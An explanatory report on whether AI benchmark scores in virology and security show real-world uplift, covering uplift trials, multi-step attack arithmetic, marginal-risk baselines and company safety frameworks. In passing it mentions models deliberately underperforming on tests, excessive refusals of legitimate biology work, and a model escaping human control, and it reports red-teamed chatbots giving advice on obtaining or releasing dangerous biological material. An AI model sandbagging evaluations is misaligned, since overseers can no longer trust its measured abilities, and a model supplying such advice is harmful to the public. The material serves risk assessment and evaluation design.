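# Whether AI Test Results Transfer to the Real World, and What a Model Adds to Information Already Available

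## How a test score is supposed to show real-world impact

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, test new models for knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, mostly in biology and computer security. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a model answers without a human user. The answers are scored by a program or against a rubric. Benchmarks are quick to run, and developers often publish the results when they release a model. These tests don't measure whether a beginner could do expert work with the model's help, though people tend to read a high score as a sign of that. Evidence on that question is much harder to get.

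Two results from 2025 show how hard it is to infer real-world impact from a test score. By that spring, the leading models were outscoring virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions about laboratory practice. The virologists got only 21.1% right on the questions that need no image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That summer, novices in a trial spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that together stand in for making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the 77 novices who had the leading models as well as the internet completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the 76 who had the internet alone. Only four people in the first group and five in the second completed them, so the trial cannot rule out a real benefit. But the novices with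 models did not have a higher completion rate, even though the models had outscored virologists on the written test.

### From a score to a harm

An argument that a benchmark score shows real-world danger makes five claims, and each after the first is inferred from the one before: the model scored well; it has the tested ability, at least under test conditions; a real user can get useful help from that ability; the help lets someone do something they could not have done before; and harm follows. Each inference needs its own evidence, and any of them can fail while the rest hold.

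Inferring ability from a test score depends on construct validity, which is whether the test measures the ability its designers say it measures. A score can overstate ability if the questions cover only the part of the job that a model makes easy, or if graders reward fluent and wordy answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments on people using AI, lists both among its threats to validity. A score can also understate ability, depending on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to draw out what a model can do. A model may also deliberately underperform in a test, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Even a sound score measures only the ability that the questions test. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes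 the Virology Capabilities Test as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk, and not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

Even if a model has the ability that a benchmark tests, a beginner may not be able to draw on it. In a benchmark question, an expert has already noticed the problem, picked out the facts that matter and put them in technical language. A novice has to do all of that alone and then judge whether the answer is any good. Hong and colleagues think this may explain much of the gap they found. Laboratory work also calls for tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put in writing, so a text answer may not convey it. Their rival explanation is that participants got less out of the models than a practised user could have. The first explanation implies that benchmarks overstate what models do for beginners, while the second implies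 that the trial understates what better-trained beginners could do. Both may be true, and the trial cannot show how much each contributes.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a design that would help show where the advantage is lost. It runs the same task three ways: with people alone, with the model alone, and with people using the model. If the model does well alone but people using it do badly, they are failing to use what the model can provide. If the model also does badly alone, the benchmark was measuring something other than the task.

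A person may find a chatbot invaluable and still achieve no more than they would have with a search engine. Uplift is the change in what a person can achieve because they have the model, compared with the counterfactual, which is what the same person could have done without it. This comparison depends on a baseline, the set of tools and information the person is assumed to have had instead, and the choice of baseline is itself disputed. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so an uplift trial compares two groups on the same task, one with the model and one without. The group without it, called the control arm, usually has the internet. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output, seldom includes such a comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the exercise normally stops once the harmful text appears, before anyone has asked what a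 motivated person could have found without the model.

A trial also raises the question of external validity, meaning whether a result found under test conditions holds for other people, tasks and settings. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the job. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating how similar these tasks are to the dangerous ones, and checking the ratings by seeing whether results on one safe task predict results on another. That would be an improvement, but extrapolating from the safe tasks to the dangerous one would still depend on judgment. Hong and colleagues did not test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they warn against concluding that the participants could have carried out a whole project.

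For ability to lead to harm, an actor must also want the harm and carry it out. A threat model describes who would do this, by what steps and with what resources. Safeguards on a released model, such as refusals, filters and account controls, may deny that actor the help that trial participants got. The 2025 trial ran the models without their safety classifiers, so its results concern what the models could offer rather than what a public chatbot would tell a stranger. The damage from a completed attack also varies a great deal. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) treats risk as a scenario together with its probability and consequence, and notes that the consequence depends on vaccines, public behaviour and even the weather. Probability and consequence can also offset each other, because a more harmful strain is harder to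 get and may provoke a stronger public health response.

### Two ways to count uplift

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that some organisations apply it to any gain in human performance and others only to help for malicious users, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. Even when "uplift" means the effect on a person, it can be expressed in two ways, which can give opposite impressions.

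A person succeeds with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it. Uplift can mean the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ / p₀, which statisticians call the risk ratio ("risk" here means only the probability of the outcome). A difference of 0, or a ratio of 1, means that the model did not change the probability of success.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, which task the models helped with most depends on whether the gain is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the control arm, a gain of about 14 percentage points and a ratio of 1.25. In a later task, measuring a quantity of RNA, the gain was under 4 points, less than a third of the gain for cells, but the ratio was higher, at 1.58, because few people in either group succeeded (roughly 10% against 7%). Neither gain was statistically significant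 among all the participants, so the figures only illustrate the arithmetic here.

The difference is usually more useful for judging danger, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the expected number of extra successes. Per million attempts, a doubling adds one success if p₀ is one in a million and 200,000 if p₀ is one in five. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, arguing that it is easy to read and carries over between tasks with different units. They give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect a trial should be able to detect, but such a gain could be trivial or disastrous depending on p₀.

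The ratio is also unreliable when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because dividing by zero gives infinity. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made possible something that was impossible before. This is sensible if p₀ really is zero, but a trial can hardly establish that. With 76 people in the control arm, a true success rate of nearly 4% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty, and then a single success in the other group would trigger the warning.

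The uplift ratios in Vaccaro and colleagues' table of earlier studies run from 0.94 to 2.5. Each divides one score by another, such as scores for a written plan or for the accuracy of an answer, and none is a ratio of success probabilities. A plan that earns twice the marks isn't necessarily twice as likely to work. It might be no more workable, or the extra marks might be for the one detail that made it workable.

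### What help at one step is worth

Serious attacks take several steps, and a test usually covers only one or two of them. Walsh divides a biological attack into five steps, from forming a plan to delivering the agent. If success at one step doesn't change the odds of success at the others, the probability of completing the attack is the product of the probabilities of the steps.

If a person has a 50% chance of passing each of five steps, their chance of passing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. A model that raises the chance to 90% on two of the steps raises the overall chance to 0.9² × 0.5³, or 10.1%, which is an increase of 7 percentage points and a risk ratio of 3.2. If one of the other three steps instead had a 1% chance of success, the chance of completing the project would be 0.06% without the model and 0.20% with it. The ratio would still be 3.2, because the hard step multiplies both chances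 by the same factor, but the difference would shrink to 0.14 percentage points. For every thousand people who tried, the model would add one or two successes instead of seventy.

Help adds very little at a step that people already pass 95% of the time, because even perfect help multiplies the overall chance of success by only about 1.05. In general, help at one step can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p, where p is the chance of passing that step without help. This limit is 2 when p is 50% and 100 when p is 1%.

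| Five-step project | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps at 50%; model raises two to 90% | 3.1% | 10.1% | 7.0 points | 3.2 |
| Same help, but one unaided step is at 1% | 0.06% | 0.20% | 0.14 points | 3.2 |
| Four steps at 50%, one at 95%; model raises the 95% step to 100% | 5.9% | 6.3% | 0.3 points | 1.05 |
| Four steps at 50%, one at 1%; model raises the 1% step to 10% | 0.06% | 0.63% | 0.56 points | 10 |

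So it matters which steps a model helps with. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a mathematical model of such chains and found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits an actor. Walsh's rough ratings, which he offers as one person's judgment, give an unskilled actor a high chance of forming a plan and a low chance of acquiring, producing or weaponising an agent. If he is right, even a model that is superb at planning can add little at that step. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, goes further and argues that for the most destructive kind of agent, one step is so much harder than the others that easing the rest changes little. He reasons from general principles and has no measurements of the steps, so the size of that barrier is his estimate. The second row of the table shows what follows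 if such a barrier exists.

Gains too small to notice at each step could be large over the whole chain, because they multiply. In a trial by OpenAI, assessors marked the accuracy of people's written answers on five tasks out of 10. The trial found no statistically significant difference between people with and without a chatbot. Walsh treated the marks as probabilities of success and multiplied them across the five steps. This gave an average chance of success of 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it, the same as if each step had gone from about 35% to about 44%. Assuming 100,000 deaths from a successful attack, expected deaths would rise from 500 to 1,700. Walsh calls the exercise notional, and it should be treated that way, because a mark of four out of ten for a written answer does not mean a 40% chance of completing the task, and multiplying five noisy numbers magnifies the noise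 along with any real effect.

### Long chains and repeated attempts

Olvera does the same multiplication in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is about 0.8%. Olvera concludes that the overall odds will stay extremely low even if a model helps an unskilled actor with some of the steps.

The calculation is right, but it allows only one try at each step. People who fail at a laboratory procedure or a break-in can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A step that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty attempts. If Olvera's imaginary actor gets three tries at every step, the chance of passing each step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and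 the chance of completing the whole chain rises from 0.8% to 39%.

Olvera's essay contains much of the reply to this. For someone working in secret, each round of testing brings delay and danger, materials spoil, and an actor who skips the checks may discover a failure only several steps later. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of ending the project, through discovery, injury or lack of money, a step that works on 5% of attempts will eventually succeed 51% of the time, however patient the actor is. If that chance is 20%, the step will succeed 21% of the time. The protection in a long chain therefore depends less on the number of steps than on the consequences of failure. These vary widely between fields, and are almost nil for a failed guess on a practice copy of a computer system.

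Attempts are not independent either. Repeating a procedure can overcome bad luck, but someone who has misunderstood it will fail the same way each time. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts within the eight weeks. Among people who succeeded at assembling DNA, the median number of attempts was two, yet more than four in five participants never succeeded. Some of those never made an attempt, and others may have run out of time. Still, if everyone had faced the same odds on every try, with success typically coming on the second, we would expect far more of them to have succeeded. A model might help by explaining what went wrong, a benefit that success rates can miss. Among people who succeeded at growing cells, the median number of attempts was three with the models and four without, which would matter to an actor who can make only three.

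The other assumption, that the steps are independent, fails in the same trial. In the control arm, about 55% of people succeeded at growing cells, 18% at assembling DNA and 12% at producing a harmless virus. Multiplying those rates predicts that 1.2% would succeed at all three, but 6.6% did. Part of the gap arises because the trial's rules didn't let anyone try the third task before succeeding at the first, but accounting for that raises the prediction only to 2.2%. The 6.6% represents only five people, so it is an uncertain estimate. The most likely explanation for the remaining gap is that people who are good at one of these tasks tend to be good at the others.

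When people differ in this way, a long chain of steps protects mainly against the less capable. Suppose half of a population passes each step 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average at every step is 50%, as in the first example, but nearly 30% of people would complete five steps instead of 3%, and almost all of them would be from the capable half. *Who Should We Fear More* reaches a similar result for biological attacks, where the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor even though weak actors are far more numerous. It also finds that weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of necessary steps falls. A model could have a comparable effect without removing any steps if it made a weak actor better at all of them. In the mixed population, moving one person from the lower half to the upper raises their chance of finishing from 1 in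 100,000 to 59%, a far larger improvement than any seen in the novices of 2025.

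## What counts as information already available elsewhere

Information can be available in several senses, and an attacker may need more than the weakest of them. The distinction matters because people who doubt that a model makes an attack easier often argue that its answers are already on the internet. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, early scepticism about AI and biological weapons rested on the same argument, that a chatbot couldn't give a malicious person any knowledge that a search engine didn't already offer. If that is right, uplift is close to zero however well the model scores on a benchmark.

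### Five senses of "available"

A harmless example is a homeowner whose old boiler keeps switching itself off. A scan of the service manual is online, but to find it she needs the model number and the technical name for the fault. The wiring diagram is in a second document and the advice about a discontinued part is in a forum thread, so she has to combine them and notice where they conflict. Then she has to understand them, which a heating engineer would do at a glance. Finally, she has to adapt the instructions to her own boiler, in which somebody replaced a valve years ago, and work out what went wrong when her first repair fails.

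"It is on the internet" may be true of the manual and still say little about whether she can mend the boiler. Each sense of the phrase also needs different evidence:

| Sense in which information is available | How researchers could check it |
|---|---|
| It exists in public | Locate the documents |
| This person can find it | Give similar people a search engine and a time limit |
| They can assemble it from scattered sources | Ask them for a complete plan and have experts mark it |
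| They can understand it | Ask them to apply it to a case they haven't seen |
| They can fit it to their own problem and correct failures | Have them carry out the task |

The checks further down the table take more time and resources. An expert with a good library can do the first in an afternoon, but the last requires a trial with real equipment, so most public argument relies on the first.

Sometimes a model changes only how long a search takes. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites two randomised experiments in which search tools built on language models halved the time people spent on a task. People were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Such a tool might save a patient searcher only a few hours, but it can give an answer to someone who would otherwise have given up. Jasper Götting, a researcher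 at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, describes the second case when he tells Transformer that a synthesised answer is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Researchers can measure how often people fail at that search, which depends on who they are.

The argument from public information is therefore strongest for trained people working in their own field, who can already find, understand and adapt what others have published. It is weaker for novices. But novices may also be unable to use a model's answers, as was perhaps true of many participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues. In that case, neither the internet nor the model makes the information available in a form they can use.

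### The dispute of April 2026

A public dispute in April 2026 mixed up the different senses of "already available". In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), scientists shared more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots gave advice on obtaining, making or releasing dangerous biological material. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist hired by an AI company to test its model, said the model answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask". If so, the model did something a search engine does badly, because a person has to know a problem exists before looking up the solution.

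A Google spokesperson said that the company's biologists had reviewed the conversations with an earlier Gemini model and found the information public and harmless. In one conversation, Gemini had ranked threats to the cattle industry and estimated the economic damage from each. The facts behind such a ranking could all be public even if no one had published the ranking itself, so Google's reply shows that the information exists but not how much work the model saved.

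Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what someone would need to act. Her point was that the answer might not work, which could be true even if none of it were public. OpenAI's spokesperson made a claim about uplift, saying that one ChatGPT conversation did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". OpenAI appealed to public information only in a separate criminal case in India, saying that the suspect had sought material already accessible online.

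Any of these replies could be correct, but neither side offered a comparison with what a similar person could have done without the model. Red-teaming usually lacks this comparison. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

The people who started the conversations were also experts and knew what to ask. One scientist asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that compiles long reports, for a virus protocol and received an 8,000-word response. He judged that it was not entirely accurate but could still significantly help someone with malicious intent. That depends on how serious the errors were and whether such a person could find them, which nobody tested.

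### Marginal risk in six steps

By then, researchers had been working for more than two years on how to make such comparisons. They began with open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves. The developers can't recall the models or see how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards by training the models further. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued that the critical question was marginal risk, meaning the risk these models add beyond that of closed models or older technology, and found little evidence on it.

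Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, then turned the question into a procedure, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

1. Set out a threat model.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond what the second and third steps have established.
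5. Consider how easily people could build new defences, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. One was fake sexual images of real people, where the risk was already high because people had long used Photoshop and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 images with older methods. Open image models still added to that risk. Non-experts could use versions tuned to depict a particular person, guardrails were easy to remove, and there were documented victims. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and the defences poor.

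In 2024 the researchers judged that open models posed a low marginal risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had free tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model. At the sixth step they recorded an assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported growing evidence that the leading laboratories' models could plan and conduct attacks, especially with lowered safeguards. This evidence casts doubt on the assumption, but it doesn't by itself overturn the 2024 judgement on open models, because it concerns the laboratories' own systems.

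The researchers also applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In a 2023 study of biological risk, for instance, they found neither an account of the existing risk nor evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. In a summary for Stanford HAI, a university institute, they call an MIT study a cautionary tale about leaving out comparisons with closed models and web search.

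The framework doesn't settle which sense of "available" should count at the second step. Kapoor and colleagues observe that open models can generate accurate information about pandemic pathogens and that the same information is already on the internet, but this again shows only that the information exists. An analyst who considers only existence will record a marginal risk near zero, while one who asks whether the intended user could have assembled the information may record a larger one. Kapoor and colleagues do acknowledge other limits. Their procedure gives no way to weigh risks against benefits, covers only threats that somebody has thought of, and can't make developers coordinate.

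The US government adopted the same approach a few months later. A presidential order had required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on such policy, to report on open weights. NTIA (2024) counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models and from other technology such as search engines, and added by future open models to the risk from those already released. The report recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions.

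Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult", even with perfect forecasts of what models could do. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model was too dangerous to release might come only after its release. NTIA also warned against reading its third condition as permission to distribute an unsafe model because others already exist.

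### Baselines before and after AI

NTIA's third condition includes existing open models in the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a baseline post-AI if it includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and pre-AI if it excludes modern AI, as a baseline of 2023 technology would. It reviews developers' safety policies and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

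The choice of baseline can change the answer a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people attempt some harmful task. Ten would succeed with the tools of 2021, 18 with the best model already on the market, and 20 with a new model. The new model doubles the number of successes compared with the pre-AI baseline, but raises it by 11% compared with the post-AI baseline. A government deciding how much protection society now needs should look at the rise from 10 to 20. A company deciding whether to release the model should look at the rise from 18 to 20, provided that the older model will stay on the market and that people who want to misuse it know about it.

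Each baseline has practical drawbacks. A pre-AI baseline stays fixed, so results from different years are comparable, but nobody can fully recreate the internet of 2021 or find volunteers who have never learned anything from a chatbot. A post-AI baseline is closer to the attacker's real choices, but it goes out of date when the next model is released. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the London non-profit GovAI, also mentions comparisons with a company's own previous model. That comparison is easy to make because the company has both models, but it is a poor guide to the attacker's options if a competitor has already released something better.

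### Baselines in company safety frameworks

Large developers publish safety frameworks, documents that state which abilities would require which safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with such a framework in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the baseline for this comparison as "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This pre-AI baseline prevents the threshold from rising as chatbots improve. But OpenAI may also take competitors' models into account when it decides on safeguards. The framework's section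 on marginal risk allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

Under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the 2021 comparison may not last.

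Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The wording changed with version 3.0, which took effect that month and which Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.3, of May 2026, as the latest.

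In the rewritten policy, Anthropic recommends measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following them, because no single developer can ensure safety across the industry. Instead, it makes "competitor-contingent commitments", under which it aims to stay in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Under both the old clause and the new commitments, a careless competitor reduces what Anthropic has promised to do. The old clause let Anthropic do less if a competitor fell short, and the new commitments require it to do more only if competitors keep up.

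*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite, says Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about such constraints than to make promises a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Anthropic now also publishes regular Risk Reports. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these are meant to be candid about a model's absolute risk even when its marginal risk is small, which would disclose some of the risk hidden by using competitors as the baseline.

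Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company adjust recommended security levels if a model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security. It adds that some protections have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them. In February 2025, Meta set the most demanding test, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

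Microsoft and Amazon say less about competitors. Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools and information, which it says include open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, and gives internet search as its example. The same model could therefore give a substantial advantage over the tools Amazon names and almost none over those Microsoft names.

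### What a company would have to know about its competitor

To invoke a competitor clause properly, a company has to show that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues see difficulties with all three. Companies have trouble measuring even their own models. For example, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether it had crossed the relevant threshold. Companies know less about other companies' models, whose developers may exaggerate what the models can do and keep some of the safeguards confidential. Commercial pressure also makes a company more likely to overrate a competitor's model or underrate its safeguards, since either error lets the company spend less on its own safeguards.

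Even with perfect information, relaxing safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if malicious users know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable, and the third unlikely because two models may have complementary strengths. The first condition could fail if, for instance, an attacker uses the best-known chatbot without knowing that a less famous one would be more helpful.

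The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the number of people harmed depends on how many people use it, so a second chatbot with the same fault can harm a second group. The argument also fails if the danger is that a model escapes human control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, almost double the chance for one model.

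### Five releases that each look small

The largest problem with a post-AI baseline is that it changes as developers release new models. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 attempts at a harmful task succeed without modern AI, and developers then release five models, each raising the success rate by 20% over its previous level.

| Release | Successes per 10,000 attempts | Rise over previous release | Rise over pre-AI baseline |
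|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | | |
| First | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 144 | 20% | 44% |
| Third | 173 | 20% | 73% |
| Fourth | 207 | 20% | 107% |
| Fifth | 249 | 20% | 149% |

The last figure comes from 1.2⁵, which is about 2.49. A company that accepts any rise below 25% would approve all five models. It would also miss that the number of successes added per release grows from 20 for the first to about 41 for the fifth. More frequent releases would make each step look even smaller, since ten releases that each add about 9.5% would produce the same total rise.

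If five companies made one release each, every one of them could truthfully report a 20% increase, and no report would show the combined increase of 149%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model could seem incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called the problem "risk creep".

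Real gains may not compound this neatly, because a new model may help with the same steps as the last one and add little, and defences may improve in the meantime. But a company that measures only against the latest competitor can't tell whether that has happened. Comparing the fifth model with the pre-AI baseline as well would show the total gain.

### Whether a competitor's release is an excuse

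Critics of marginal reasoning object that every company can use it as an excuse at the same time. If three companies each release a model that could help the same attacker, removing any one model leaves the attacker with two others. Each company can correctly say that its own model made no difference, although the attacker would have failed if none of the three had been released. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker employed in turn at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable. The researchers also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

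Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that blame doesn't matter, because withholding what others already offer prevents very little misuse. If 100 people want to misuse a model, and 95 of them would switch to a competitor's model and do just as well, a refusal stops five people. It may also turn away far more than five legitimate researchers. Sanderford told The New York Times that Anthropic knowingly accepts some excessive refusals in biology, and sceptics quoted in the same article fear that restrictions could hold back work such as drug discovery.

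The reply is right about what one company can achieve alone, but the companies could achieve more together, as the objection says. In the example, joint refusal would stop all 100 people if no other route existed. A company that counts only the five has little reason to go first, and its competitors can do the same calculation. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it compares itself with should slow a decline but can't stop one, because the least careful developer, which may have promised nothing, still determines how far the others may go.

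The reply is probably strongest for open-weight models, which stay available permanently. A competitor with a closed model can fix its weak safeguards, so that model belongs in the baseline only until they are fixed.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar distinction. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing a company to compare its model with open models when deciding how well to protect it from theft. They find it less clear whether the code also allows this comparison when the company decides on safeguards against misuse.

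### How long an advantage lasts

Safeguards on a closed model are useful only until an open-weight model can do the same things without safeguards, so their value depends on how long that takes. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* reports that NTIA advised the US government to track how long capabilities take to pass from leading proprietary models to open ones.

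The five releases above show why the length of the lag matters. Suppose all five are closed and open models trail by two releases. When the fifth appears, anyone can download the equivalent of the third, which raises the success rate to 73% above the pre-AI baseline. Perfect safeguards on the two newest models would prevent the remaining 76 successes per 10,000 attempts, about half of the total rise. If open models trailed by only one release, the safeguards would prevent 41, a little over a quarter. In either case, the protection for a given model ends when open models catch up, so its lasting value depends on what people do in the meantime, such as improving the screening of DNA orders.

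A lag in benchmark scores is only a rough guide to this delay. Open models might catch up quickly in computer security and slowly in biology, or the reverse, so a lag measured in one field may not apply to the other. Running a large open model also takes hardware and some expertise, which may delay an isolated amateur longer than an organised group. But a somewhat weaker open model that answers every question may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed one that refuses.

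### AI answers inside search engines

Having a model is now harder to distinguish from having only the internet, because search engines answer many questions with a model. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 to measure how often Google showed an AI Overview, an answer written by a model and placed above the usual links. In the United States, the share of queries with an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67%. The number of countries where the feature appeared rose from 7 to 229. Because the queries did not change, the increase must come from Google's policies or technology.

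AI answers in search results matter for every trial whose control group has only the internet. For example, if 10% of people succeed at a task with the search engines of 2021, 14% with a search engine that gives AI answers, and 20% with a leading chatbot, a trial that leaves the AI answers on will measure a gain of 6 percentage points, although the gain over the pre-AI baseline is 10. A small difference between the two groups could then mean that models help very little, or that both groups had help from one.

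The size of the distortion is uncertain. Aral and colleagues drew their queries from ordinary searches, including shopping and general knowledge, and the rate of AI answers may be quite different for specialised laboratory questions. The rate can also change suddenly. Google gave AI answers to about 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025, so control participants in two trials a year apart could receive very different help even if their instructions were the same. The rate also varies by country. In 2025, a volunteer in France would have seen no AI Overviews, while one in Switzerland would have seen them for more than half of the test queries.

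Researchers can deal with this by choosing the baseline deliberately. Blocking AI answers in search results brings the control arm closer to a pre-AI baseline, which a threshold like OpenAI's requires. Leaving them on gives a better estimate of what a chatbot adds for someone using a search engine today. If the researchers record only that the control arm had "internet access", readers can't tell which effect the trial measured.

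## Tests of the model alone

A benchmark can show whether a model answers questions better than human experts, but not what a person would gain from using the model. But companies have relied on benchmarks to decide how dangerous a model might be, and they had a good reason to when models were weaker.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The best-known benchmark of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the leading models of 2025 outscored virologists. Chow's *Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic* reports that researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC designed the test. They consulted virologists to produce 322 very hard practical questions about tasks such as isolating viruses, growing tissue and working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio chose methods that have both legitimate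 and harmful uses and left out overtly hazardous material. The test therefore measures knowledge that a weapon-maker and an ordinary virologist would have in common.

To get a question right, the model must select every correct statement from a list. Guessing rarely works in this format. If a question lists five statements, any of which may be true, there are 32 possible answers, so a random guess has about a 3% chance of being right. On an exam question with four options and one right answer, the chance is 25%. Virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their declared areas of expertise, which would be worse than guessing on an ordinary exam but is far better than guessing here. (The 21.1% quoted earlier is for the questions without images.)

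Experts often answer only some of the questions, so testers also report the share of experts that a model beats. Götting and colleagues, who introduced the test in April 2025, found that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, ten times each. The best score on the text-only virology questions more than quadrupled over that period, and o3 did about twice as well as the experts.

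In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. It scored 52.0%, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore all the experts. SecureBio also publishes a dashboard of its results on more than a dozen measures and reports that leading models have passed the expert baselines and are still improving.

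The model that beat every expert still got nearly half the questions wrong. The experts got more than three-quarters wrong, so a low score evidently doesn't prevent someone from doing virology. In a laboratory, experts can look at the cells, ask a colleague, or repeat the experiment with one thing changed. A beginner relying on a model that is right about half the time on hard questions has to work out which answers are right, or have the time and money to try the wrong ones too.

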